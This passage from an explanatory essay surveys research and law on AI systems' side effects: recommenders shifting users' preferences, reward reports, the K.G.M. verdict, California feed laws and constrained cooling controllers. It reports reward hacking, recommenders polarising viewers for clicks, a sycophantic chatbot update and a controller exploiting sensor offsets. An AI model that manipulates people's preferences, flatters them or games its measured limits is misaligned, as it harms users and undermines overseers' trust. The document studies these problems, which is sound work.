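In the polarisation example, balanced and partisan items can affect a neutral viewer's later clicks only by changing her opinions. Once the forecast fixes her opinions, the items differ only in the immediate click, which is worth 0.5 for the balanced item and 0.4 for the partisan one, so the balanced item is better at every discount factor. If the default is a balanced feed, she stays neutral in the forecast. With a discount factor of 0.95, always showing balanced items is then worth 10 and always showing partisan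 items is worth 8. Always showing partisan items would be worth 13.2 if the gain from polarising her counted.

A recommender with a discount factor of 0 would also choose the balanced item, but the path-specific objective still allows some planning. The app in the first section could play a 6-minute video because it leads to two more, as long as this doesn't depend on changing what the viewer wants.

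Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the forecast keeps the person on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route.

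If the person ends up in the river anyway, for instance because the agent made a random move, the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often what designers want, since the agent adapts to changes it did not try to cause. But the agent has no incentive to help the person out of the river. Likewise, if random exploration polarises a viewer, the next forecast starts from her new opinions, and the recommender shows her partisan items.

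The researchers also tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly with all three kinds of forecast, and accuracy barely fell. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but increased it by the end of training.

No method stopped the drift completely, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them. A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face many attempts to influence them. But if the content that most interests someone also radicalises her, a recommender can radicalise her without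 any incentive to do so.

The forecast is also difficult to make because it describes what would have happened to the same person under a different action, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot determine this for effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Designers must also measure beliefs at least partly and make an ethical decision about which parts of a person's mind count as delicate.

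### Estimating preference shifts and charging for them

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues assume that every recommender influences its users. They propose predicting this influence before launch and training the recommender to avoid suspicious changes in users' preferences.

The prediction model learns from logs of what past recommenders offered and what people chose. It estimates a user's preferences from her history, and an assumed formula converts these into the probability that she will choose each item. Training adjusts the estimates so that the predicted choices match the logged ones. To test a new recommender, the designers let it make an offer, simulate the user's choice, add both to her history and repeat. They do this for many users to predict how the recommender would change their preferences and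 choices.

Carroll and colleagues don't define which changes are good. They compare the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes that they consider unlikely to be harmful. One comparison is with the user's initial preferences, and the other is with the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. In their experiments, the penalised recommender maximised the total over time of

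$$\hat r(x_t, u_t) + \hat r(x_t, u_0) + \hat r(x_t, u_t^{\text{rand}})$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose and $\hat r(x,u)$ is how engaging item $x$ is to someone with preferences $u$. The three terms use her actual preferences, her initial ones and those she would have under random recommendations.

In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and users start near 130°. Suppose engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's preferences and an item. If the recommender moves a user's preferences to 270° and shows her items there, her engagement is 1. But those items score $\cos 140° \approx -0.77$ by her initial preferences, which cancels most of the gain.

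The table shows results for recommenders trained and tested on the true simulated users. The short-sighted recommenders maximised only the next reward, and the others used reinforcement learning to maximise reward over many steps.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
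| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and moved users' preferences towards a single spot. The penalty kept preferences closer to both baselines but cut that recommender's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss. The rise in the sum is less surprising because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

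A real platform would have to train its recommender on predicted users. When trained this way, the penalised long-term recommender scored 15.52 with the true users and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The prediction model ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised recommender a score of 7.17, more than double its true score, an error that makes a harmful recommender look safer than it is.

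Carroll and colleagues used only simulated users in the experiment, and they deliberately gave the recommender a reason to manipulate those users. They modeled the users on an economic theory in which people gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. They expect real people to change in more complicated ways.

The choice of baseline also matters, because random items can change people too. In the polarisation example, a random feed that is half partisan would polarise 79% of neutral viewers within 30 items, so a recommender that polarised most of its viewers would look natural by comparison. The initial-preference baseline would flag this, but also every later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on that baseline alone would try to keep people's preferences fixed.

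In the same example, the platform could charge the recommender an amount $c$ once, at the step after a viewer becomes polarised. With a discount factor of 0.95, a neutral viewer who sees only balanced items is worth 10 and a polarised viewer who sees partisan ones is worth 16. A partisan item loses 0.1 expected clicks now and has a 0.1 chance of gaining $6-c$ at the next step. The recommender breaks even when

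$$0.1 = 0.95 \times 0.1 \times (6 - c)$$

which gives $c \approx 4.95$. With any higher charge, the balanced item is better. (The impact penalty in the previous section had a threshold of 4.7 because it applied one step earlier.)

The required penalty depends on how far ahead the recommender plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, the recommender gains 30 instead of 6 by polarising a viewer, so the penalty has to exceed 29. If the platform detects only half of the cases, the penalty has to exceed 58. A path-specific objective works without a penalty but requires a forecast of the viewer's opinions.

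### Which preferences should count

If a system can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide whether it should serve the person's old preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this choice with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These extend the usual state with a variable $\theta$ that represents the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same action can be good under one reward function and bad under another.

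In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates exposure at −100, but after the first exposure he would believe the theories and rate each further exposure at 100. If each exposure counts according to his preferences at the time, three exposures are worth $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so the system has an incentive to convert him.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that a person's initial preferences can also be a poor guide. Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

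The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | It can pay to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It can pay to convert Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old views, or make Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives no credit for helping people improve on that course, and can still make Derek a poet |
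| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It still rewards clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead the person away from that version |
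| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction is allowed |

Carroll and colleagues compare several of these objectives to existing methods. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning resemble real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it, by which time it may have persuaded or flattered them. Path-specific objectives and the 2022 preference-shift penalty resemble natural-shifts reward.

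ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the designer chooses one that cannot be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because his present self objects to any exposure. As with impact penalties, someone has to define inaction.

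Changing the horizon does not solve the problem either. A longer horizon gives the system time to influence people in more ways and to collect more reward from doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which one action permanently changes the person's preferences. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, maximising real-time reward means making the change once the horizon is long enough. But a short horizon can leave out the later harm from influence. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that optimises for later reward has an incentive to avoid it.

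Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Designers cannot derive that decision from the mathematics, because the numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a patient who dreads physiotherapy and is later glad of it.

### Education and discovery

Good teachers change what their students care about, and a recommender can introduce someone to music she comes to love. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through such interactions. Even asking a question can shape the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran add that some institutions rightly try to change preferences, as public health campaigns do with smoking. They also cite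 scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work and care, which is a reason not to treat existing preferences as beyond question.

Krueger and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that removing an incentive to change people does not prohibit change. They don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. A music app with a path-specific objective can play jazz to someone who will probably enjoy it now, and the objective does not penalize the app if she develops a passion for jazz.

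But the app will not help her acquire a taste. Suppose the partisan items in the worked example are jazz records and a "polarised" listener is one who has learned to love them. The numbers are the same, so the path-specific objective rules out the jazz as it did the partisan items. ParetoUD would rule it out too if her present self would rather hear something else.

A tutor is meant to change the student. Its designers could leave the student's knowledge out of the delicate state and reward the tutor for improving it, while still treating the student's values as delicate. Separating knowledge from values is fairly easy for algebra but harder for history, where learning more may change a student's politics. Therapy is harder still, because patients often want to change how they feel and what they value.

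Kanwal and Tran would allow a limited amount of influence, measured against a baseline policy, instead of trying to remove it all. This leaves room for education and discovery, but designers again have to measure influence and decide how much is too much.

Another option is to let users steer the system. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to plan. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. One example is a listener who wants calm music while she works but gets carried away by a favourite singer. If she plays 10 songs on average when she starts with the singer and 4 when she starts with calm music, she has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time before calm music brings the app more listening.

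With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. Other users end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "not this", can considerably reduce how far ahead users need to plan. The model assumes that the user's interests stay fixed during a session, so it covers how she can steer a system towards what she already wants, but not how she might choose new tastes.

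## Fourth view: make objectives and deployments answerable to outsiders

Each technical remedy requires designers to make a choice that affects other people, such as which states are off limits, which baseline counts as normal, or which parts of a person's mind a system should leave alone. On Interstate 24, engineers chose how far to slow the traffic for drivers who had no say in it. A fourth group of researchers would require designers to disclose such choices and would give outsiders the means to contest them.

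Whether an effect counts as a side effect depends partly on what the designers wanted. If they never considered the people behind the car, or the town that shares its water with the data centre, they won't count harm to those people as a fault. The Reward Reports paper by Gilbert and colleagues therefore says that, for many systems, choosing a reward "amounts to a political decision".

More data would not settle that decision. The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues describes a hypothetical self-driving car company that tries to work out the right reward for a whole city by adjusting routes and prices. The company could measure travel times and fuel use, but people often discover what they want from their streets by arguing about them, boycotting a service or changing the zoning laws. Settling the question by optimisation would bypass that process.

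### Four design choices

The white paper lists four choices that designers make and ties a risk to each.

| Choice | What designers decide | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow of information |
| Rewards | What the system tries to accumulate | Reward hacking |
| Information | What the system observes and which actions it can take | Regulatory capture |
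| Multiple agents | Whether several learners train together | Goodhart's law |

A system that plans over a longer horizon needs information about more of its surroundings. For example, researchers have designed recommenders that plan for creators' satisfaction as well as viewers'. Such a system has to combine data about two groups with different interests, and it could use what it learns about one to influence the other. The white paper calls this an inappropriate flow if it breaks the norms that people in those roles rely on.

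Designers can look for reward hacking by removing one term of the reward at a time and seeing how the behaviour changes, but several rewards may pass this test. Gilbert and colleagues compare building a dishwasher with teaching a child to wash dishes. Both produce clean dishes, but the dishwasher changes how people use the whole kitchen. The test can't determine whether the designer had the right to make that change.

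Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. The white paper extends the term to systems whose choice of inputs becomes the standard for everyone else. At a four-way stop, people coordinate with glances, gestures and horns. Self-driving cars that respond only to distance are easier to train, but if they dominate a city, officials may have to redesign its crossings around them. Jaywalking is a precedent, since the concept took hold as pedestrians gave up most of the street to cars.

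Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people respond to it strategically. Agents that train together can learn to anticipate one another, but they may then react faster than a regulator can intervene. The white paper cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss. It recommends that designers show that losses cannot spread beyond a set threshold and tell regulators which simulated environments they used for testing.

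The one-to-one pairing is too simple. In the earlier polarisation example, the horizon and the reward caused the problem together, because a longer horizon let the system earn more reward by changing the viewer. The list is more useful for deciding what to ask before deployment than for predicting what will go wrong.

### What a Reward Report contains

A Reward Report is a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and what happened after they deployed it. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. Both can remain accurate while the system's effects on people change. A Reward Report has six sections:

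| Section | Questions for the designers |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, for how long, and whom can people contact? |
| Optimisation intent | What is the goal? Which measures are in the reward, and which do you only monitor? What reward hacking have you seen? |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests does the system affect, and how can they contest its decisions? |
| Implementation | How did you weight the reward? What does the system observe, and how often do you retrain it? |
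| Evaluation | How did you test it, and how far do the results apply to real use? |
| System maintenance | When will you revise this report, and what has changed since the last one? |

The report separates performance metrics, which designers use to train or tune the system, from oversight metrics, which they only watch. Cursor's engineers noticed Composer's needless questions through the share of its responses that contained edits. That share would have been an oversight metric.

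Designers revise the report on a schedule they have to justify, and also whenever a trigger occurs, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold or an authorized group demanding an audit. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

Triggers matter most for systems that change quickly. At one version every five hours, Composer could go through about 1,750 versions in a year. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within four days, so an annual review would have come far too late. That update added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal, so a rule that any new reward signal triggers a revision would have required one before launch.

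The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through conversations with the public. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from Meta's published documents with help from the chatbot's designers. They traced three kinds of feedback:

- In control feedback, a language model with 175 billion parameters responds to each message.
- In behavioural feedback, users flag responses that are biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta uses the flags in later updates.
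- In exogenous feedback, Meta shares data on the chatbot's performance, which other researchers may use to build different chatbots.

This analysis raised questions that a description of the language model alone would not answer. Does Meta judge the chatbot by the length of its conversations or by the ratio of negative to positive feedback? How often will Meta retrain the model? Which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation?

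The example shows that outsiders can write a useful report when a company cooperates, but not that companies would cooperate when the answers are embarrassing, or that anyone would act on them. The white paper suggests that people harmed by a system could use Reward Reports in court as "design receipts". Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its product causes, whatever it intended. Under negligence, the claimant has to show that the producer failed to prevent harm it could have foreseen. A published list of known failures would help to prove this, so a company has a reason to list fewer failures.

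### Replacements for engagement

Disclosing a poor objective doesn't improve it. Platforms have tried several alternatives to clicks and time spent, such as favouring posts that start conversations, as Facebook did from 2018. But a count of comments doesn't distinguish a friendly exchange from a quarrel. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal article on the results, titled *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.*

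Another option is to ask people whether they valued what they watched. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube described asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counting only videos with four or five stars as time well spent, and training a model to predict ratings for everyone else. Suppose viewers watch one video for 10 minutes and 40% of them value it, while they watch another for 6 minutes and 90% value it. The first video averages 4 valued minutes per viewer and the second averages 5.4, so the second ranks higher by valued time despite its shorter watch time.

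The result depends on who answers the survey. If satisfied viewers are three times as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, 67% of respondents will say they valued the first video and 96% will say they valued the second. The estimates become 6.7 and 5.8 valued minutes, so the first video ranks higher again. Surveys also record people's preferences at the time they answer, so someone whom a recommender has polarised may sincerely give partisan videos five stars.

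Twitter users could click "See less often" on a post. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a 2021 paper by Milli, Belli and Hardt that the white paper cites, uses these rarer clicks to estimate how much likes, replies and other common actions reveal about whether a person values a post. The method still depends on people noticing that something is bad for them and taking the trouble to object.

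Retention, or whether people come back, penalizes clickbait that drives them away, but it also rewards compulsion. A viewer in a neutral mood who has an 80% chance of returning each day stays for 5 days on average. If a recommender can make her anxious enough to raise that chance to 90%, she stays for 10. Retention also counts it as a failure when someone leaves because she found what she needed. Gilbert and colleagues warn that a recommender with a long horizon could learn to detect when someone is about to leave and intervene, which would make it harder to distinguish valuing the content from being addicted to the algorithm.

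Using several measures helps, but a measure loses much of its value as a check once it becomes part of the reward, as happened with OpenAI's thumbs ratings. A platform that starts to optimise for survey answers therefore needs another way to find out whether its users are better off.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Lawsuits can force a company to defend its design choices even if it has published nothing about them. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a woman known as K.G.M. She was 20 at the time of the verdict and testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. The jury awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of it. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial, according to Tech Brew's *What will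 social media look like in the future?* (2026).

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore focused on design features such as infinite scroll, which removes natural stopping points, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. In a pre-trial order, Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) allowed this approach. Judge Carolyn Kuhl reasoned that a company can be liable for a feature even if the feature did harm by keeping someone watching other people's content.

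The companies had also asked for separate rulings on recommended content and curated feeds. Kuhl refused because California procedure does not allow a court to decide part of a claim in this way. The jury then received an instruction that left it little of the question to decide. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the instruction, under which a company could not be liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M.

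Given the instruction, the verdict is not a finding either way on whether recommendation algorithms harmed her, although her lawyers criticised them and some accounts of the case, including Tech Brew's, list them among the features at issue. The verdict also did not depend on whether either company used reinforcement learning.

The jury had to decide whether negligent design was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which need not be the only cause. The evidence included her testimony and that of an expert who said such features could cause harms like hers. This evidence supports a conclusion about one person, but not an estimate of how often the features harm others.

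On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence of harm from Meta's design "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. At this stage, the judge decides whether the evidence could support the verdict, not whether she would have reached it. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

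In August, the federal Ninth Circuit court of appeals let about 2,400 similar suits proceed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers design features. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court lacked jurisdiction at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not make a company immune from suit.

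### California's law on personalised feeds

California's SB 976, signed in 2024, targets the recommendations that the K.G.M. jury had to disregard. It bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's feed to one hour a day by default and will require platforms to assess users' ages by 2027.

Meta, Google and TikTok argued that selecting posts for a feed is a form of speech, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects platforms' choices about moderating content. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's law while the case continues. As Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Davila distinguished banning posts about self-harm, which expresses a value judgement, from showing someone cat videos because a model predicts she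 will watch them, which expresses no view about cats. He called the second kind of feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

This ruling concerned the companies' chances of success. It was not a final judgment on the law and did not establish that feeds cause addiction. The companies appealed. In October, California told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). On 4 November, the same three companies sued over AB 1709, another California law that prohibits addictive feeds for minors. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the state, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the suits mostly repeat the arguments Davila rejected.

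Davila's comparison with a mirror assumes that the feed reflects interests people already have. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender changed simulated users' interests in ways that increased clicks. If real feeds do the same, the comparison is weaker, though the feed wouldn't necessarily count as speech.

By contrast, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that the output of TikTok's algorithm was TikTok's own expression. The case concerned a video that TikTok showed to a girl who had not searched for it. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* explains that Section 230 did not block the claims because it covers only other people's content. Platforms that call their recommendations speech to gain constitutional protection may therefore lose the protection of Section 230.

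### Objections and replies

Critics of the verdict say that social media delivers speech, not a drug. Calvert quotes the columnist David French, who argues that some of this speech is harmful but that American law allows restrictions on speech only in narrow circumstances. Opponents of SB 976 point out that in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors without parental consent. MediaPost's *California Petitions To Reinstate Curbs* reports California's reply that SB 976 targets "addictive features, not their content". In K.G.M.'s case, Kuhl similarly said that features such as endless scrolling affect how people use a platform whatever they are viewing.

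This reply is stronger for autoplay than for recommendations. A court can consider the effect of autoplay without knowing which video comes next, but a recommender's purpose is to choose that video. If the harm comes from a series of videos about dieting, for example, it's hard to separate the design from the content.

The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which Calvert also quotes, objects to the causal claim. K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can increase vulnerability to mental illness, and most children who use social media do not develop severe problems. But a company can be legally liable for contributing substantially to harm that also has other causes. That rule is reasonable for compensating one person, but a regulator deciding how to change a feed for millions needs to know how large the contribution is.

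The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky questions the idea of addiction itself. He points out that television series and novels are also "addictive" by design, because they use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading. One answer is that a learned feed adapts to each person, while a cliffhanger is the same for everyone. This answer supports California's law better than it supports the verdict, because infinite scroll and autoplay don't need to adapt to anyone.

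The main psychiatric manuals do not list social media addiction as a diagnosis, although the World Health Organization's includes gaming disorder. The jury compensated K.G.M. for anxiety, self-harm, body dysmorphia and emotional distress, so her damages did not depend on a diagnosis of addiction. The lack of an agreed definition matters more for anyone who wants to base a limit, a penalty or an oversight metric on addiction.

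### European duties

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, even if no individual has proved harm. These include risks to users' mental health and risks that stem from the platforms' recommenders. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing the recommender, and pay for an independent audit each year. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

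These duties partly overlap with those of a Reward Report. The Act also requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, but they can do so without publishing the reward function, the discount factor or the objectives they considered and rejected. An outsider could learn that watch history affects the ranking without learning whether changing what people want to watch increases the system's reward.

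## Can the limits be written down in advance?

A platform that must list its systemic risks and an engineer who programs limits into a boiler both need someone to identify the harms in advance. Many control engineers think this is possible, at least for machines with known dangers. Researchers who favour penalising impact or removing incentives doubt that any such list can be complete.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that designers cannot foresee every side effect. Some effects are hard to imagine, some appear only when customers use a product in places unlike the test site, and some depend on preferences that differ between people and cultures. One of the paper's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only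 after the product reached Asia.

A limit can also cause a side effect. Self-driving cars in Boston had a rule against running into obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that would not move out of the street. Engineers later programmed the cars to edge forward to startle the birds.

These cases show that lists can start out incomplete. A field trial of cooling systems gives better evidence of how large the gaps are when experts write a list for one plant they know well.

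### Learned cooling in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The trials took place on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, a learned controller called BCOOLER ran the chiller plant, which cools water that is then used to cool the indoor air. Chillers work like large refrigerators, and cooling towers release the heat outside.

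Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and set 12 values. These included the target temperature of each chiller, the flow and pressure of the water, and the number of pumps and towers in use. Ordinary controllers then worked towards those targets. The reward was the plant's energy use, counted as a negative number. BCOOLER chose its settings in four steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed every limit on actions.
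2. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each combination over the next 15 minutes. Each network predicted the energy use and the most extreme value that each of 24 limited measurements would reach.
3. It discarded every combination that seemed likely to break a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of decisions it explored instead, favouring promising combinations on which the networks disagreed.

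The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights, so they tended to disagree about unfamiliar situations. For a measurement with an upper limit $u$, a combination survived the third step only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. Suppose that the water must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.2 degrees but not if it is 0.6. Exploratory actions had to pass the same filter.

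The team had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER learned from the buildings themselves, retraining every day on all the data collected so far. Engineers wrote rules for the number of chillers to run instead of having BCOOLER learn it. To avoid switching a chiller more than once every two hours, a controller has to predict demand two hours ahead, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

For three months at each site, BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling system on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

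This is much stronger evidence than a simulation or a comparison with last year's bills. The conventional controllers had been tuned before the trials, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. However, the trials took place between seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, because a controller has few options when equipment is running near full capacity.

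The reward also covered only the chiller plant, so it did not count the electricity used by fans elsewhere in a building. BCOOLER sometimes saved energy by supplying water as warm as the temperature limit allowed, which can make those fans work harder. The limit restricted this effect, but the published savings do not show how much of it remained.

### Eighty-three limits

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. Luo and colleagues drew these up with Trane and the facility managers before the trials. The managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they had never needed to list every such situation in mathematical terms. One temperature limit consisted of nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

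The first list of limits was too strict. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. For example, suppose one rule requires a flow of at least 2,000 gallons a minute and another forbids raising the flow by more than 500 at a time. If the flow is 1,200, no setting satisfies both. When limits conflicted, the conventional controller took over, and engineers worked out which limits to change.

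The team also found mistakes in the limits by comparing the two controllers. Several times, the conventional controller took an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Both controllers also broke some of the limits on sensor readings, at about the same rate. Trane and the researchers concluded that some limits were too tight and relaxed them.

Errors of this kind are easy to find because they stop the controller or waste energy. A missing limit does neither. If nobody had thought to limit humidity in the clinic, for example, BCOOLER would have kept running and its energy figures might have improved. The revisions show that experts can remove unnecessary limits, but they are weaker evidence that experts can find missing ones.

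The reported comfort levels don't settle this either. Luo and colleagues say that occupants stayed as comfortable as before, but their evidence is that the plant stayed within the managers' limits. The Darmstadt heating network stayed within its limits too, yet it supplied heat poorly. A survey of occupants would have been an independent check on their comfort.

The trials support one argument for using limits instead of penalties, which is that limits are easier for people to specify. Luo and colleagues considered adding a penalty to the reward for each violation, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. These operators could set temperature limits, though they sometimes had to revise them. They also accepted small violations, because weather and demand made it impossible to guarantee that every future sensor reading would stay within the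 limits.

### Limits that depend on sensors and predictions

Even a correct limit applies to a sensor reading, and sensors drift. At one point, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main thermometer on the supply pipe. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F on the main thermometer. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to 45 °F and saved energy.

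That was useful if the main thermometer was accurate. If it had drifted and read 2 degrees too low, the same setting would have supplied water at 47 °F while every record showed the plant within its limit. From those readings alone, BCOOLER could learn how the two sensors differed but not which one was right.

More seriously, the predictions of early versions of the networks did not depend on BCOOLER's actions. Most of the original data came from the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules and rarely varied many of its settings, so a network could predict energy use quite accurately from weather and demand alone. A filter that relies on such a network is useless because the prediction is the same for every combination of settings, and the filter either passes them all or rejects them all.

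Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this, so the team wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low, but less when demand is high. A test changed the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checked whether the prediction moved in the right direction by about the right amount. The team came to rely mainly on a few dozen relationships like this to decide whether to deploy a new version.

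The team then cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, accepting a higher average error in some cases so that the networks would respond to actions. They also stopped training on the conventional controller's data, although they had about ten times more of it than of BCOOLER's own. BCOOLER's data covered more varied actions, partly because BCOOLER explored. This makes it hard to set limits that are reliable from the first day, because a learned filter needs data on unusual actions before it can evaluate them.

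BCOOLER had other safeguards while it learned. The building's management system checked each command and could change it. The conventional controller took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much, and staff could switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations worried them. An operator then had to turn it back on by hand.

### Google's data centres

BCOOLER grew out of a system for cooling Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built software that recommended settings for human operators to apply. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the reported 40% cut in cooling energy because the result had not been peer reviewed and could not be reproduced. Operators found applying the recommendations laborious, so the companies built a version that controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI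 for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how that version worked.

Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system dropped actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against a list of limits the operators had written. The data centre's local controller then checked the chosen action against a separate list. If the system broke a limit, control passed smoothly to conventional rules, and operators could take over at any time.

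Two lists are safer than one if different people write them, because one may include a harm that the other omits. But both can omit a harm that nobody at the company has thought of. Most of the other safeguards respond to broken limits, low confidence or lost communication, so the main protection against an unlisted harm is an operator who notices it and intervenes.

Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings but made unfamiliar situations less likely. Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. These figures are weaker evidence than BCOOLER's because the baseline was past performance, not a conventional controller running under the same conditions. Google's limits were also provisional, since it planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

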